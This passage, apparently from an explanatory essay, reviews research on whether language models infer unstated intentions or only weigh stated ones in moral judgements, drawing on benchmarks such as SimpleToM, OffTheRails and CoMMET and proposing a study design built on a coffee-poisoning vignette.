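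The reminder raised the judgement scores by 16 to 59 points, so the same model can give very different verdicts depending on whether the prompt states what the character knows. The reminder differs slightly from a narrator's sentence added to the story, because it is only the model's opinion and it also signals that awareness is relevant.

Drawing a model's attention to mental states seems to matter a lot. GPT-4o scored 39.2% when the researchers told it to think step by step, and 86.7% when they also advised it to consider what each person was aware of. The advice didn't reveal what anyone knew, so the model could evidently use a character's ignorance in a verdict, but usually didn't consider it unless the prompt drew attention to it. This supports the worry that stating a mental state can exaggerate how much a model considers mental states that nobody points out.

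GPT-3.5's results are another reason to doubt that the reminder's content explains the whole effect. The model answered the awareness question incorrectly 63.5% of the time, so its reminder usually included the claim that the character knew about the problem. That should have made its judgements harsher, yet its judgement score rose from 29.1% to 53.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 54.6% to 27.2%, although it had answered 88.1% of the awareness questions correctly.

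A model can reason at length without considering what a character knows. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. When Gu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to think step by step, its reasoning started from the danger of the snake and ended with the prediction that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the prompt advised it to consider awareness, its answer was that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and would probably offer to help carry the toolbox.

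The marking is more debatable in another story. William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a co-worker who doesn't know this invites him to play beach volleyball and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Even after being advised to consider awareness, Claude-3.5-Sonnet called this expectation unreasonable because William might have all sorts of reasons to decline. The benchmark counts the answer as an error, but a thoughtful person could agree with it, since the objection didn't depend on the co-worker knowing about the bite.

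### Diagnosing the application gap

Models might fail to apply what they infer because they lack the ability, or because they have it but don't use it without help. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving three fairly small models different kinds of help.

The first kind of help was the reminder from *SimpleToM*. The second was a worked example, a behaviour question about a related story with its correct answer. The third was brief training on that same example. The researchers attached a small set of adjustable weights to the top quarter of the model's layers, updated them in three steps and reset them before the next question. If a model improved after such limited help, it would be hard to argue that the task was beyond it.

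Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of behaviour questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage of judgement questions.

| Model | No help | Reminder | Worked example | Reminder and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.7 / 74.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 66.4 / 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 / 26.2 | 63.2 / 34.0 | 66.0 / 14.0 | 69.7 / 33.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.6 / 3.1 | 74.8 / 17.6 | 73.4 / 26.8 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

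Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the reminder. Adding training to the reminder raised scores by only 1.3 to 5.5 points across the three question types. The worked example helped every model predict behaviour, but it made Qwen and Llama worse at judging it. A model can therefore learn to predict that Mary will pay for the crisps without becoming less likely to criticise her for it.

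Saxena and colleagues conclude that models can close part of the gap when given help, and that ordinary testing understates what they can do. They accept that the help may have supplied some of the knowledge the models needed. They also think the remaining errors don't prove a lack of ability, because another kind of help might remove them.

Without help, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 74.0% of the judgement questions correctly in Saxena and colleagues' experiment but only 23.4% in Gu and colleagues'. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.2% in the first and 54.6% in the second. Saxena and colleagues scored answers by the probability the model assigned to each option's text, without having it write a reply, which may explain some of the difference. In small models, the gap between awareness and judgement scores depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In Saxena and colleagues' results, Qwen scored only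 nine points lower on judgement than on awareness.

GPT-oss-20B is an extreme case, scoring 100% on awareness and 3.1% on judgement. It may have understood every character's ignorance and ignored it in nearly every judgement. The results also can't rule out a fixed preference for "no" on the awareness question and "not reasonable" on the judgement question. Each question has the same right answer every time, so a model with those preferences would get almost the same scores.

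It's also unclear whether the newest models still have the gap. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the most recent frontier model in either study, and it scored 98.5% on awareness and 40.0% on judgement. Saxena and colleagues tested no model larger than 20 billion parameters and say the question remains open for frontier models.

They also used the DynToM benchmark, which is more relevant to intention. It follows two characters through five scenes, with questions about what they believe, feel, intend and do. Each question has seven or eight options, so guessing would score about 14%. On questions about a character's state in a particular scene, Qwen scored 30.5%, Llama 29.6% and GPT-oss 16.6%. The models' high awareness scores on SimpleToM therefore don't show that they can identify mental states in general.

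The models still got most questions wrong when they were told the mental states. When Saxena and colleagues gave them a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for all five scenes, overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. Many of the questions were about how a character's state had changed between scenes, and a list of the states was evidently not enough to answer them.

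### Intention implied by causal structure

One of the factors in *MoCa* is whether harm is a means or a side effect, which can also imply an intention. The death on Hank's side track is a side effect. But if he pushed a man in front of the train to stop it, the harm would be his means of saving the five, and it would be hard to say he didn't intend it.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) uses this distinction in a benchmark called OffTheRails. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios, each with eight versions. In one scenario, an architect can renovate a park, which will improve its facilities but disappoint residents by closing it for a while. The versions vary in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the architect renovates the park or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

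One hundred people each rated 16 items from ten of the scenarios for how permissible the agent's conduct was and whether she intended the harm. When the harm was a means rather than a side effect, they rated intention slightly higher, by an estimated 0.19, and permissibility slightly lower, by 0.09. Whether the harm was avoidable had more effect, changing the intention rating by 0.33 and the permissibility rating by 0.24. The effect on intention is odd, because Noor is trying to do the same thing whether or not the city would have closed the park anyway. As with the chairman in Knobe's story, participants may have been rating something closer to responsibility than to what the agent was trying to achieve.

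GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both generally gave lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means, and also when it was avoidable. But they often answered the intention question with a neutral rating or the lowest one. Their ratings also correlated less with each other on intention (0.30) than on permissibility (0.63), so asking only about permissibility would have made the models look more alike than they were.

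The low intention ratings may be reasonable. In the "means" version of Noor's story, closing the park may be a means of renovating it, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities. A reader could reasonably say that Noor didn't intend their disappointment. GPT-4 also had trouble telling means from side effects when it wrote both kinds of story together, so the researchers had to generate them separately.

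The OffTheRails stories don't leave everything to inference, since the "means" version includes the phrase "as a means to". A model could respond to those words without working out how the harm contributes to the plan. OffTheRails therefore falls between tests that state intentions and tests that leave them unstated. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because both models date from 2023.

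### Working backwards from an action

Inferring someone's intention usually starts with what they do. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could infer a character's beliefs and desires from his actions, and whether it would reason the same way about two situations that differ only on the surface.

In the first scenario, a man named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he likes one or both kinds of fruit. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container he would open, for every combination of beliefs, tastes and actual contents.

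GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that takes account of beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, and less well with simpler versions that ignored one or more of these. But it is easy to do well on this task by accident. Jason can have nine combinations of beliefs about the two containers and three combinations of tastes, which makes 27 cases. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks it has something he likes and the box doesn't, which is true in four cases. A system that always answered "box" would therefore be right in the other 23, or 85% of the time.

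In the second situation, waiting replaces walking, and every case has an exact counterpart in the fruit story. A man at a film festival can attend a screening in 5 minutes or another in 90 minutes. Each film is an action film, a romance or both, and he has beliefs about the films and likes one or both genres. If GPT-4o had a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, its answers in one setting should predict its answers in the other. The correlation between its action predictions in the two settings was only 0.48.

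The researchers then reversed the task by telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what he believed or wanted. The correlation between its answers in the two settings was 0.78 when it was given his tastes and had to infer his beliefs, 0.18 when it was given his beliefs and had to infer his tastes, and 0.39 when it had to infer both together. GPT-4o was least consistent when inferring what the character wanted, which is the closest of these tasks to intention reading.

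The design may exaggerate that inconsistency. If Jason opens the nearby box and believes that it has both kinds of fruit, we can't tell from his choice which fruit he prefers. A good reasoner would be unsure in such cases, and trivial differences between uncertain answers could lower the correlation. The two situations also may not feel equivalent, because walking 50 steps is little trouble, but many people would watch a film they like less to avoid a 90-minute wait.

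Muchovej and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's predictions often didn't fit its own inferences. Suppose the model infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples. If it is then told that Jason dislikes apples, it should predict the same walk, even if the original inference was wrong. This test is useful because a model can pass by reasoning the same way in both directions, even if it doesn't reason as people do.

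The title accurately limits the conclusion to GPT-4o. The researchers tested a May 2024 version in November 2024, so the results don't show how later models would perform. Jason always wants fruit he likes, so the study also doesn't test whether GPT-4o could tell which of two competing aims explained an action, such as sweetening somebody's coffee or poisoning it.

### Finding what matters in a longer story

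A story can leave the reader to infer a character's mental state and to decide which details are morally relevant. Short vignettes rarely require the second, because the author has already removed nearly all the irrelevant details. Even in the version of the coffee story that gives evidence of Grace's intention without stating it, most of the details are clues.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that this editing makes models look better than they are. They asked six models to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

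The first experiment used 12 published vignettes, three of them from OffTheRails. The researchers recruited 22 people to answer the same questions and chose the best human response to each vignette. Another 590 people then compared responses in pairs and said which was better at each of the five tasks.

None of the models did reliably worse than the human responses on any task, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest advantage at identifying relevant features, with an estimated log-odds of 0.33, which means it would beat the human response about 58% of the time (1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.33</sup>) ≈ 0.58). The advantage is modest, but the researchers had picked the best human answers, which made the comparison harder for the models. However, the vignettes were already in print, so the models may have seen them in training.

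For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed morally relevant features with irrelevant details. This time, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The researchers conclude that standard vignettes may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the writer has already separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

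The reversal is good evidence that success on familiar vignettes doesn't guarantee success on other stories, but its cause is less certain. The new scenarios were both unfamiliar and full of distractions, and either difference could have hurt the models. If the models had relied on remembering published vignettes, they might have done worse on any new scenario, even one without distractions. The ratings also measure which answer people preferred, so a model could have lost because of what it missed or how it presented its answer.

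The difficulty in these experiments also applies to intention, although the experiments don't isolate mental states. In a realistic account of Grace's day, the label on the container might appear among descriptions of the tour guide, the machinery and the weather. A model that could infer her intention from the label might still fail because it didn't identify the label as important.

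## Which claims each kind of story supports

A story that states Grace's intention and a story that only hints at it can end with the same question, but the answers are not necessarily evidence of the same ability. Suppose a model condemns Grace when the narrator says she thinks the powder is toxic and excuses her when the narrator says she thinks it is sugar. This doesn't show that the model can infer what Grace thinks from hints, because the narrator has stated it in both cases.

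1. The model's verdicts differ between stories that state a harmful intention and stories that state an innocent one.
2. The stories differ in nothing else.
3. So the stated intention changed the verdict.
4. So the model can read intentions.

### The missing premise

A researcher can check whether the verdicts differ by running the stories often enough to rule out chance. It is harder to make sure that the stories differ only in the stated intention. The attempted-harm version of the coffee story also changes the label on the container and adds that Grace takes none of the powder herself. Even if only her belief changed, an unpleasant word would replace a neutral one, and models sometimes react to the word itself. If the verdicts still differ after a researcher has dealt with these problems, it follows that the stated intention changed the verdict.

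It still doesn't follow that the model can read intentions. That conclusion needs a further premise, that anything that can use a stated intention in its verdicts can also work out an unstated one. A very simple program is a counterexample. Suppose every version of the coffee story contains a sentence beginning "Grace thinks the powder is". The program takes three steps to rate how much blame Grace deserves.

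- Start at 1.5.
- If the word after "Grace thinks the powder is" is "toxic", add 1.5.
- If the word "dies" appears anywhere in the story, add 0.7.

The table compares the program's ratings with the average ratings that people gave across the 24 scenarios in Young and Saxe's 2009 experiment.

| Story | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accidental harm | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Attempted harm | 3.0 | 2.9 |
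| Intentional harm | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The close match is expected, because the program's three numbers come from the human ratings. But its verdicts do depend on the stated intention, about as much as people's do. Suppose the narrator mentions only the "toxic" label, the stolen credit and the cup that Grace keeps free of powder. The program finds no sentence about what Grace thinks, so it gives her 1.5, as it would if the label said "sugar". In the notation used earlier, *w* is 1.5, but *a* is 0.5 because the program treats every agent as innocent and half of them have harmful intentions. The measured effect of intention, *w*(2*a* − 1), is therefore zero.

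Unlike a three-line program, a language model that responds sensibly to stated intentions in thousands of differently worded stories has presumably learned something about minds. Whether it can also infer unstated intentions is in doubt. We can expect both abilities in people because long experience has shown that almost any adult who understands "Grace thinks the powder is toxic" can also spot a poisoner from the clues. Their answers to the coffee story alone wouldn't show this. For language models, there is some evidence that the two abilities don't always go together. In *MoCa*, for example, a GPT-3.5 model was much better at labelling a stated mental state than at telling whether a harm was a means or a side effect.

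*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses the mirror test to illustrate the general problem. If an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead sees itself in a mirror and touches its forehead, psychologists infer that it recognises its reflection. But an engineer could build a robot that passes the test without recognising anything, by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot.

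Rewording the stories only partly helps. "Grace is convinced that the powder is toxic" would defeat the three-line program, but its programmer could add that phrase to the list, and do the same for each later rewording. Hu and colleagues describe a similar program for multiplication, which stores the right answer to every problem it gets wrong, so its score keeps rising although it never learns to multiply. They worry that developers of commercial models do something similar when they update a model on test items it has failed. Passing many reworded stories is evidence that a model responds to the meaning of the sentence about Grace and not just to a particular word, but not that it could pass without that sentence, because every rewording still states what she thinks.

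### Two opposite errors

Stories that state a character's intention let a researcher measure how much weight it carries in a moral judgement, but they don't test intention reading. Stating the intention is therefore a flaw only in a study that claims to test intention reading. Hu and colleagues make the corresponding point about the robot and the mirror test. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that the robot recognises itself, but the test can still show recognition in people. Likewise, the three-line program doesn't discredit the coffee story as a measure of how people weigh belief against outcome.

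Stories that state the intention could produce some of the most worrying results. If a model read exactly what Grace thought and still rated accidental harm as badly as attempted harm, unclear evidence about her intention could not excuse the rating. Some practical settings also involve only weighing a known intention. Once a court has found that a defendant meant to kill, anyone who advises on the sentence has to decide how much that finding matters, not whether it is true.

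The opposite error is to conclude that a model ignores intention because its verdicts don't track intentions that the stories leave unstated. Under the formula, a model with a *w* of 4 and a model with a *w* of 0 will both show no effect of intention if neither can tell which agents mean harm. *SimpleToM* shows a similar problem with knowledge instead of intention. GPT-4o's verdicts became much more accurate once the prompt included the model's own answer about what the character knew. To show that a model ignores intention, a researcher would need a story that states it.

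A wrong answer may not show that a model is bad at inferring mental states. Hu and colleagues discuss a well-known test in which a character named Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If Sam can't see inside, several models correctly answer that she believes the bag contains chocolate. They give the same answer when the story adds that the bag is transparent. A later experiment found that people also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models. So the models' mistake may not mean that they never understood Sam's belief in the original story. The altered version requires the reader to connect transparency with what Sam can see, and a reader might fail at that without having any difficulty with beliefs.

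Hu and colleagues call such extra requirements auxiliary demands. Stories with unstated intentions tend to have more of them, because the writer has replaced one plain sentence with several clues. In the version of the coffee story where the "toxic" label faces Grace, a model must infer that she can read it. If the model misses this, its lenient verdict may reflect poor spatial reasoning.

The distinction matters to someone who relies on the model because the two failures need different remedies, even though both make the model equally lenient towards poisoners. A model that fails to identify the intention might judge well if a person pointed it out, whereas one that doesn't judge poisoning wrong would still excuse Grace after reading her confession.

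### Is using a stated belief part of theory of mind?

A good objection to drawing such a firm line between stated and unstated intentions is that stories with stated intentions also seem to require theory of mind, in the sense of the ability to reason about what other people think and want. In the accidental-harm story, a human reader has to understand that "Grace thinks the powder is sugar" describes Grace's mind and not the powder, remember at the same time that the powder is poison, realise that Grace means to sweeten the coffee, and let this count in her favour. Young children find some of these steps hard. Hu and colleagues themselves list moral judgement among the social activities that depend on theory of mind, and two of the studies they cite for this are the intention-outcome experiments that Young and Moran led.

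Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on how theory of mind is defined, which researchers haven't settled. Many define it as the capacity to attribute mental states, and so does *ToMBench* (2024), a large set of tests for language models. *At the heart of human communication* uses the same definition but also describes people as making sense of behaviour by inferring mental states. In the coffee story, a reader who accepts the narrator's statement that Grace thinks the powder is sugar has arguably attributed a belief to her, but hasn't inferred one.

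Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, tried to reduce the confusion by asking a panel of specialists to agree on terms. They recommend "mentalizing" for the general ability to attribute mental states, a definition 90% of the panel accepted. They would reserve "theory of mind" for using everyday psychological knowledge, such as the principle that what people think is connected with what they do, to think about mental states. 80% accepted this second definition, and under it the coffee story does test some theory of mind, because a human reader needs to know that people act on their beliefs to infer from "Grace thinks the powder is toxic" that she wants to poison somebody.

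Other accounts differ on whether a test must make the reader infer mental states. Hu and colleagues represent theory of mind as a mapping from an agent's observed actions, *A*, to her mental states, *M*. On this account, a story that states *M* tests only what the reader does with it. *ToMChallenges* (2023) is stricter, requiring the reader to represent mental states on the basis of physical events. But *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) emphasises tests in which people predict behaviour from mental states. These tests go from *M* to *A*, so they can start from a stated belief.

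Stated beliefs can test part of theory of mind, so the objection is partly right. They test more of it when there is a larger gap between the belief and the aim, as when Matilda sees that a child is about to dive into shallow water and says nothing. But verdicts on these stories still don't show that a model can read intentions, because someone who can reason from a given belief may be unable to work out the belief from a label and a cup. Using "theory of mind" for both abilities makes it easier to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

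### Two criteria for a good test

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, argue that most classic tests don't require people to represent anyone else's mental state, and that some don't require them to represent a mental state at all. They propose two criteria for a better test. Under the non-merging criterion, the task should require people to distinguish another person's mental state from their own. Under the mentalizing criterion, people shouldn't be able to succeed through a simpler process, such as a learned association. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024) applied both criteria to 27 tasks in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*.

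*FANToM* (2023), a test of whether models can follow who knows what in a conversation, explains non-merging with the example of a TV remote control. If you and I both think the remote is on the sofa, and you correctly say where I think it is, you may only be reporting your own belief. Only two of the four stories in the two-by-two design meet this criterion. Readers of the no-harm and intentional-harm stories share Grace's belief about the powder, so they could describe her belief correctly without thinking about her at all. In the accidental-harm and attempted-harm stories, which best separate belief from outcome, her belief is false and the reader knows it, so her belief also differs from the reader's.

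For a language model, however, even these two stories fail the mentalizing criterion, because the three-line program succeeds on them by association. Classic false-belief stories, which describe what a character saw and leave the reader to infer what she believes, do better. Quesque and Rossetti consider them adequate, according to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that Quesque and Rossetti found that tests that ask people to recognise mental states from pictures or animations don't meet the criteria, because people can do well by sorting what they see into categories.

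Whether a test meets the mentalizing criterion depends on who takes it. Tsui and colleagues, for example, rate the Faux Pas Test favourably, and adults with Asperger syndrome did badly on it in Baez's experiment. But they describe their ratings as preliminary and made them for people. A model may have read the test, the answers and several papers about it, and so have a simpler way to succeed than most patients in a clinic would. *FANToM* includes wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, which are intended to block one such shortcut.

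Non-merging is also awkward to apply to models. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that a model usually receives the whole conversation or story as input, so it has more information than any of the characters. A researcher can therefore check whether the model separates what a character knows from what the model has read. The equivalent test for intentions is less clear. *FANToM* assumes that machines have no intentions or emotions of their own. If so, a model has no intention of its own to confuse with Grace's. The nearest risk may be that a model attributes the same default intention to every agent, as people do when they presume that Hank diverted the train to save lives.

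These criteria reflect a disagreement about what should count as success. Hu and colleagues distinguish between whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it computes them in the same way. They think that studies claiming theory of mind in language models mostly address the first question, while studies denying it mostly address the second, so both could be right. The three-line program would do very well on the coffee story by the first standard. Hu and colleagues prefer the second, because no list of tests could cover every situation in which people reason about minds.

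Their preference is reasonable but hard to put into practice, because psychologists don't agree on how people infer mental states. People may apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's position, or link visible cues directly to mental states. Hu and colleagues also accept that people sometimes use lookup tables, as most of us do for 7 × 8. A more modest requirement is that success should carry over to situations that look different but have the same underlying structure. In one benchmark they recommend, a system learns from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge, then has to understand a character who saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier. The three-line program would fail that kind of test if the story were changed so that Grace worked in a bakery and the narrator described her reading a label.

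### Moral stories in CoMMET

Moral questions also appear in tests of theory of mind, where scores can be hard to interpret. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 591 short illustrated stories with 1,976 questions, modelled on a set of tasks for children. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the stories, and three people checked them. One category is "Moral Reasoning, Belief, and Knowledge". The two moral stories printed in full in the paper test quite different things.

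In the first story, Mia wipes the dining table and leaves the room. Her brother Tom climbs on the table in muddy shoes and runs away, and their father is angry with Mia when he sees the mess. The model is asked whether the father's anger is fair, whether he is angry with Tom, and whether Mia is angry with Tom. The expected answer to each question is no.

None of the three questions is about what Tom intended, and only the one about fairness requires a moral verdict. A reader could answer that one without considering anybody's mind, because Mia didn't make the mess. The other two require the reader to infer what the father and Mia know, since the story doesn't state it. The official explanation is that Mia isn't angry with Tom because she didn't see him do it, but a girl who finds muddy footprints on a table might well suspect her brother.

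The second story comes closer to contrasting belief with outcome. A teacher, Mrs Green, leaves a gold sticker on her desk as a prize for Mia. A boy, Leo, sneaks up and hides it in his pocket, then tells Mrs Green that the wind may have blown it out of the window. She believes him and tells Mia, who is sad. Leo feels guilty and puts the sticker back, and at that moment a real gust blows it out of the window. The questions for the model include whether Leo was lying, whether Mrs Green was lying, and whether Leo's earlier statement was a lie now that the sticker really has blown away.

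In this item, Leo and Mrs Green give almost the same false explanation, and one of them is lying only because of what each knows. The gust of wind tests whether the model changes its judgement of Leo because of a later event, much as a reader might judge Grace more harshly because of a death. The narrator doesn't state what Leo or Mrs Green believes, although "sneaks" and "hides" reveal much about Leo's aim. The item asks whether someone lied, not how wrong the lie was, so even a perfect score would not show how much weight the model gives to Leo's intention.

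The table shows the percentage of stories in this category that seven models and a group of human volunteers completed correctly. The first column covers stories whose text contains all the necessary information, presented without pictures. The second covers stories that also require information from the pictures.

| | Text is enough | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.5 | 71.8 |
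| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues count a story as correct only if every answer is right. The sticker story has seven questions. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get about 70% of such stories right (0.95<sup>7</sup>), and one with a 60% chance would get about 3%. Llama 4 Maverick's 2.4% could therefore come from a model that answers more than half of the questions correctly. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that answers that Mrs Green was lying from one that correctly identifies everybody's beliefs but doesn't adequately explain why Mia is sad.

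Llama 4 Maverick's jump from 2.4% to 41.0% is another reason not to treat the category as one ability. Stories that require pictures should be harder, as they seem to have been for people. But the two groups of stories mostly contain different tasks, and those tasks may have different numbers of questions.

The results also don't show that the best models understand children's stories better than adults do. The human scores come from eight volunteers, who each answered questions about 36 stories from across the benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that some volunteers overthought the questions, missed details or gave answers that were too short. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the models' answers. On 89 explanations by Claude Haiku 4.5 that Gemini and two other models marked differently, Gemini agreed with human experts 82% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4 and 29% for Claude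 Opus 4.7. Gemini was a sensible choice of marker, but it could still misjudge an unusual explanation.

The benchmark also shows how easily an unstated mental state can become a stated one. Gemini sometimes wrote stories that were too explicit, and the reviewers had to correct them. Some stories also give the model feedback between questions. In one about a boy and a toy robot, a model that correctly identifies the mother's belief is then told that "Mom thinks Leo still wants the red race car". Because the prompt now states her belief, later questions no longer test whether the model can infer it.

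Claude Opus 4.7's 90.5% is good evidence that it can usually keep track of what characters know in simple stories and use this to answer related questions, including some moral ones. It doesn't show how the model weighs intentions, because the category combines several kinds of question and the score doesn't compare matched versions in which only an intention changes. CoMMET has a separate "Intention" category, but at least some of its tasks concern what a speaker is referring to. In one, a girl asks for "the big cookie" and her father, who can't see the largest one, packs the medium one. Working out what he took her to mean does test understanding of people, but a model could do this very well and still fail to recognise that a character intends to poison someone.

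### Claims and the evidence for them

The table below shows which of five claims about a model each of the two kinds of story supports, assuming that the model did well and the researcher constructed the stories carefully.

| Claim | Stories that state the intention | Stories that leave the intention unstated |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict responds to a stated intention. | Supported, if the stories differ only in the intention and the effect survives rewording. | Unsupported, because there is no stated intention to respond to. |
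| The model weighs a stated intention as people do. | Partly supported, if people judge the same stories on the same scale. Pointing out the intention may affect a model more than it affects people. | Unsupported, because the verdict may reflect a misread intention as well as the weight given to it. |
| The model identifies an unstated intention. | Unsupported, because looking up the sentence is enough. | Supported, if the researcher asks what the agent intended and only the clues can settle it. |
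| The model uses an unstated intention without prompting. | Unsupported, because the narrator has supplied the intention and drawn attention to it. | Partly supported, if the verdict follows the clues and no question mentions the agent's mind. The model may be reacting to the clues themselves. |
| The model would do the same with real people, who may conceal their aims. | Unsupported, because real people have no narrator to reveal what they think. | Unsupported, because the writer chose the clues and decided what the right answer was. |

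A written story can only partly support a claim of unprompted use, because it always prompts its reader to some extent. Psychologists often act out false-belief scenes for children with dolls or puppets, and a child watching can look at anything. Hu and colleagues point out that in a text, everything seems somewhat relevant because someone chose to write it down. If a narrator mentions that the label faces Grace, an attentive reader will suspect that the label matters. Asking whether she acted wrongly also hints that the reader should consider what she was trying to do.

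Hu and colleagues say that language models often need explicit cues before they reason about minds. People hardly need them, as in a 1944 experiment the paper cites, where viewers attributed goals and even emotions to simple shapes moving around a screen. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, think that psychologists have mostly created the best possible conditions for demonstrating that someone can reason about minds, and have paid much less attention to how well people do it in practice. A short story with three well-chosen clues provides such conditions.

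Real people are harder still because no one can look up the right answer. *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, from CRAE, an autism research centre in London, gives the example of an actor who cries. Most people would say that he is portraying sadness, and a traditional test would mark that as correct, but he probably isn't sad. It also notes that such tests involve strangers the participant knows nothing about. They may therefore underestimate someone who is good at understanding people she knows. A model that has read months of a person's messages might have a similar advantage, which none of the stories here would detect.

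Leo hides the sticker from Mrs Green, but the narrator tells the reader about it, so the reader never has to see through his lie. An actual thief would try to deceive the person judging him, and such deception can weaken the evidence. The earlier calculation put the probability that Grace meant harm at 87%, on the invented assumption that a visible "toxic" label was 20 times as likely if she was a poisoner. Suppose nine out of ten poisoners who would have left the label visible now turn it to the wall. A visible label is then only twice as likely if she is a poisoner, the odds become 6 to 9, and the probability falls to 40%, so an innocent purpose is now more likely.

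A model could learn to recognise poisoners in stories without learning to make that correction. Chen and colleagues warn against using scores on their benchmark to claim that models can reliably infer people's beliefs, intentions or emotions in real settings, especially in hiring, healthcare or legal decisions. The warning also applies to stories that state the intention. Even if a model gives the right verdict after a narrator says that Grace meant well, a court can't rely on it to decide whether a defendant who claims to have meant well is telling the truth.

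## A study design that separates reading from weighing

A researcher can measure reading and weighing separately by building several versions of one scenario and asking one question about what the agent was trying to do and a separate moral question. Reading and weighing can vary independently in people. Kupfer and colleagues note that people differ in whether they attend to a wrongdoer's intentions and beliefs, how strongly these affect their judgement and which cues they rely on.

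### Nine versions of one scenario

The simplest version neither states Grace's intention nor gives evidence of it. After the usual opening at the factory, Grace spoons some of the powder, which is poison, into her co-worker's cup, but the co-worker leaves to take a phone call and never drinks the coffee. The text doesn't indicate whether Grace knows that the powder is poison, so a model's answers show what it assumes by default.

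The evidence versions add two clues before Grace picks up the spoon.

- Harmful intention: "The label on the container faces Grace and says 'toxic'. That morning the co-worker took the credit for a project that Grace had done alone."
- Innocent intention: "The label on the container faces Grace and says 'sugar'. That morning the co-worker told Grace that she only likes sweet coffee."

The stated versions keep the clues and add one sentence, either "Grace wants to poison her co-worker" or "Grace wants to sweeten her co-worker's coffee". The clues stay in, even though the added sentence already reveals Grace's intention, because without them the stated and evidence versions would differ in the label and the grievance as well as in the statement. Any of these differences could change the verdict.

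Each of these four stories has two endings. In one the co-worker takes the phone call, and in the other she drinks the coffee and dies. That makes eight stories, plus the version with neither clues nor a statement. The powder is always poison, so the two versions of each story differ only in their endings. Because each intention appears with both endings, it can't be inferred from the outcome, and the researcher can test whether a death makes the model more likely to say that Grace meant harm.

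For every version, the model rates how much blame Grace deserves from 0 to 10.

### Asking about the intention separately

The researcher also asks what Grace was trying to do with the powder. The possible answers are that she wanted to sweeten the coffee, that she wanted to poison her co-worker, and that the story doesn't settle it. The last answer is correct for the version without clues.

This question should be asked in a fresh conversation, because answering it first could act as a reminder. Saxena and colleagues more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour with a similar reminder.

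Similar questions affect people too. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, in *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, told children and adults stories about accidental and attempted harm. Just before asking for a verdict, they asked what the agent had tried to do and why the outcome had happened, and corrected any wrong answers. On a punishment scale from 0 to 2, participants punished attempted harm 0.58 points more than accidental harm. In an earlier study without those questions, the difference was 0.33. Correcting misunderstandings probably explains some of the increase among the youngest children. But the seven- and eight-year-olds and the adults answered every question correctly, and the increase didn't differ reliably between age groups. Ratings of how good or bad the agent was didn't change reliably, so a reminder may affect one kind of verdict more than another.

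With people, a researcher would need a separate group for each question, since anyone who had answered one would still remember the story when answering the other. A model starts each conversation afresh unless it has a memory feature, which the researcher should switch off. The same model can then answer both questions about the same story in separate conversations, without either answer affecting the other.

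Asking about intention is also useful after the stated versions, because a reader may not accept what the narrator says. In a second experiment, Nobes and colleagues told participants that the agents had been careful, then asked whether the agents had been careful. About a third of the answers from children aged four to six were wrong, as were 10% of the adults' answers.

### A worked example

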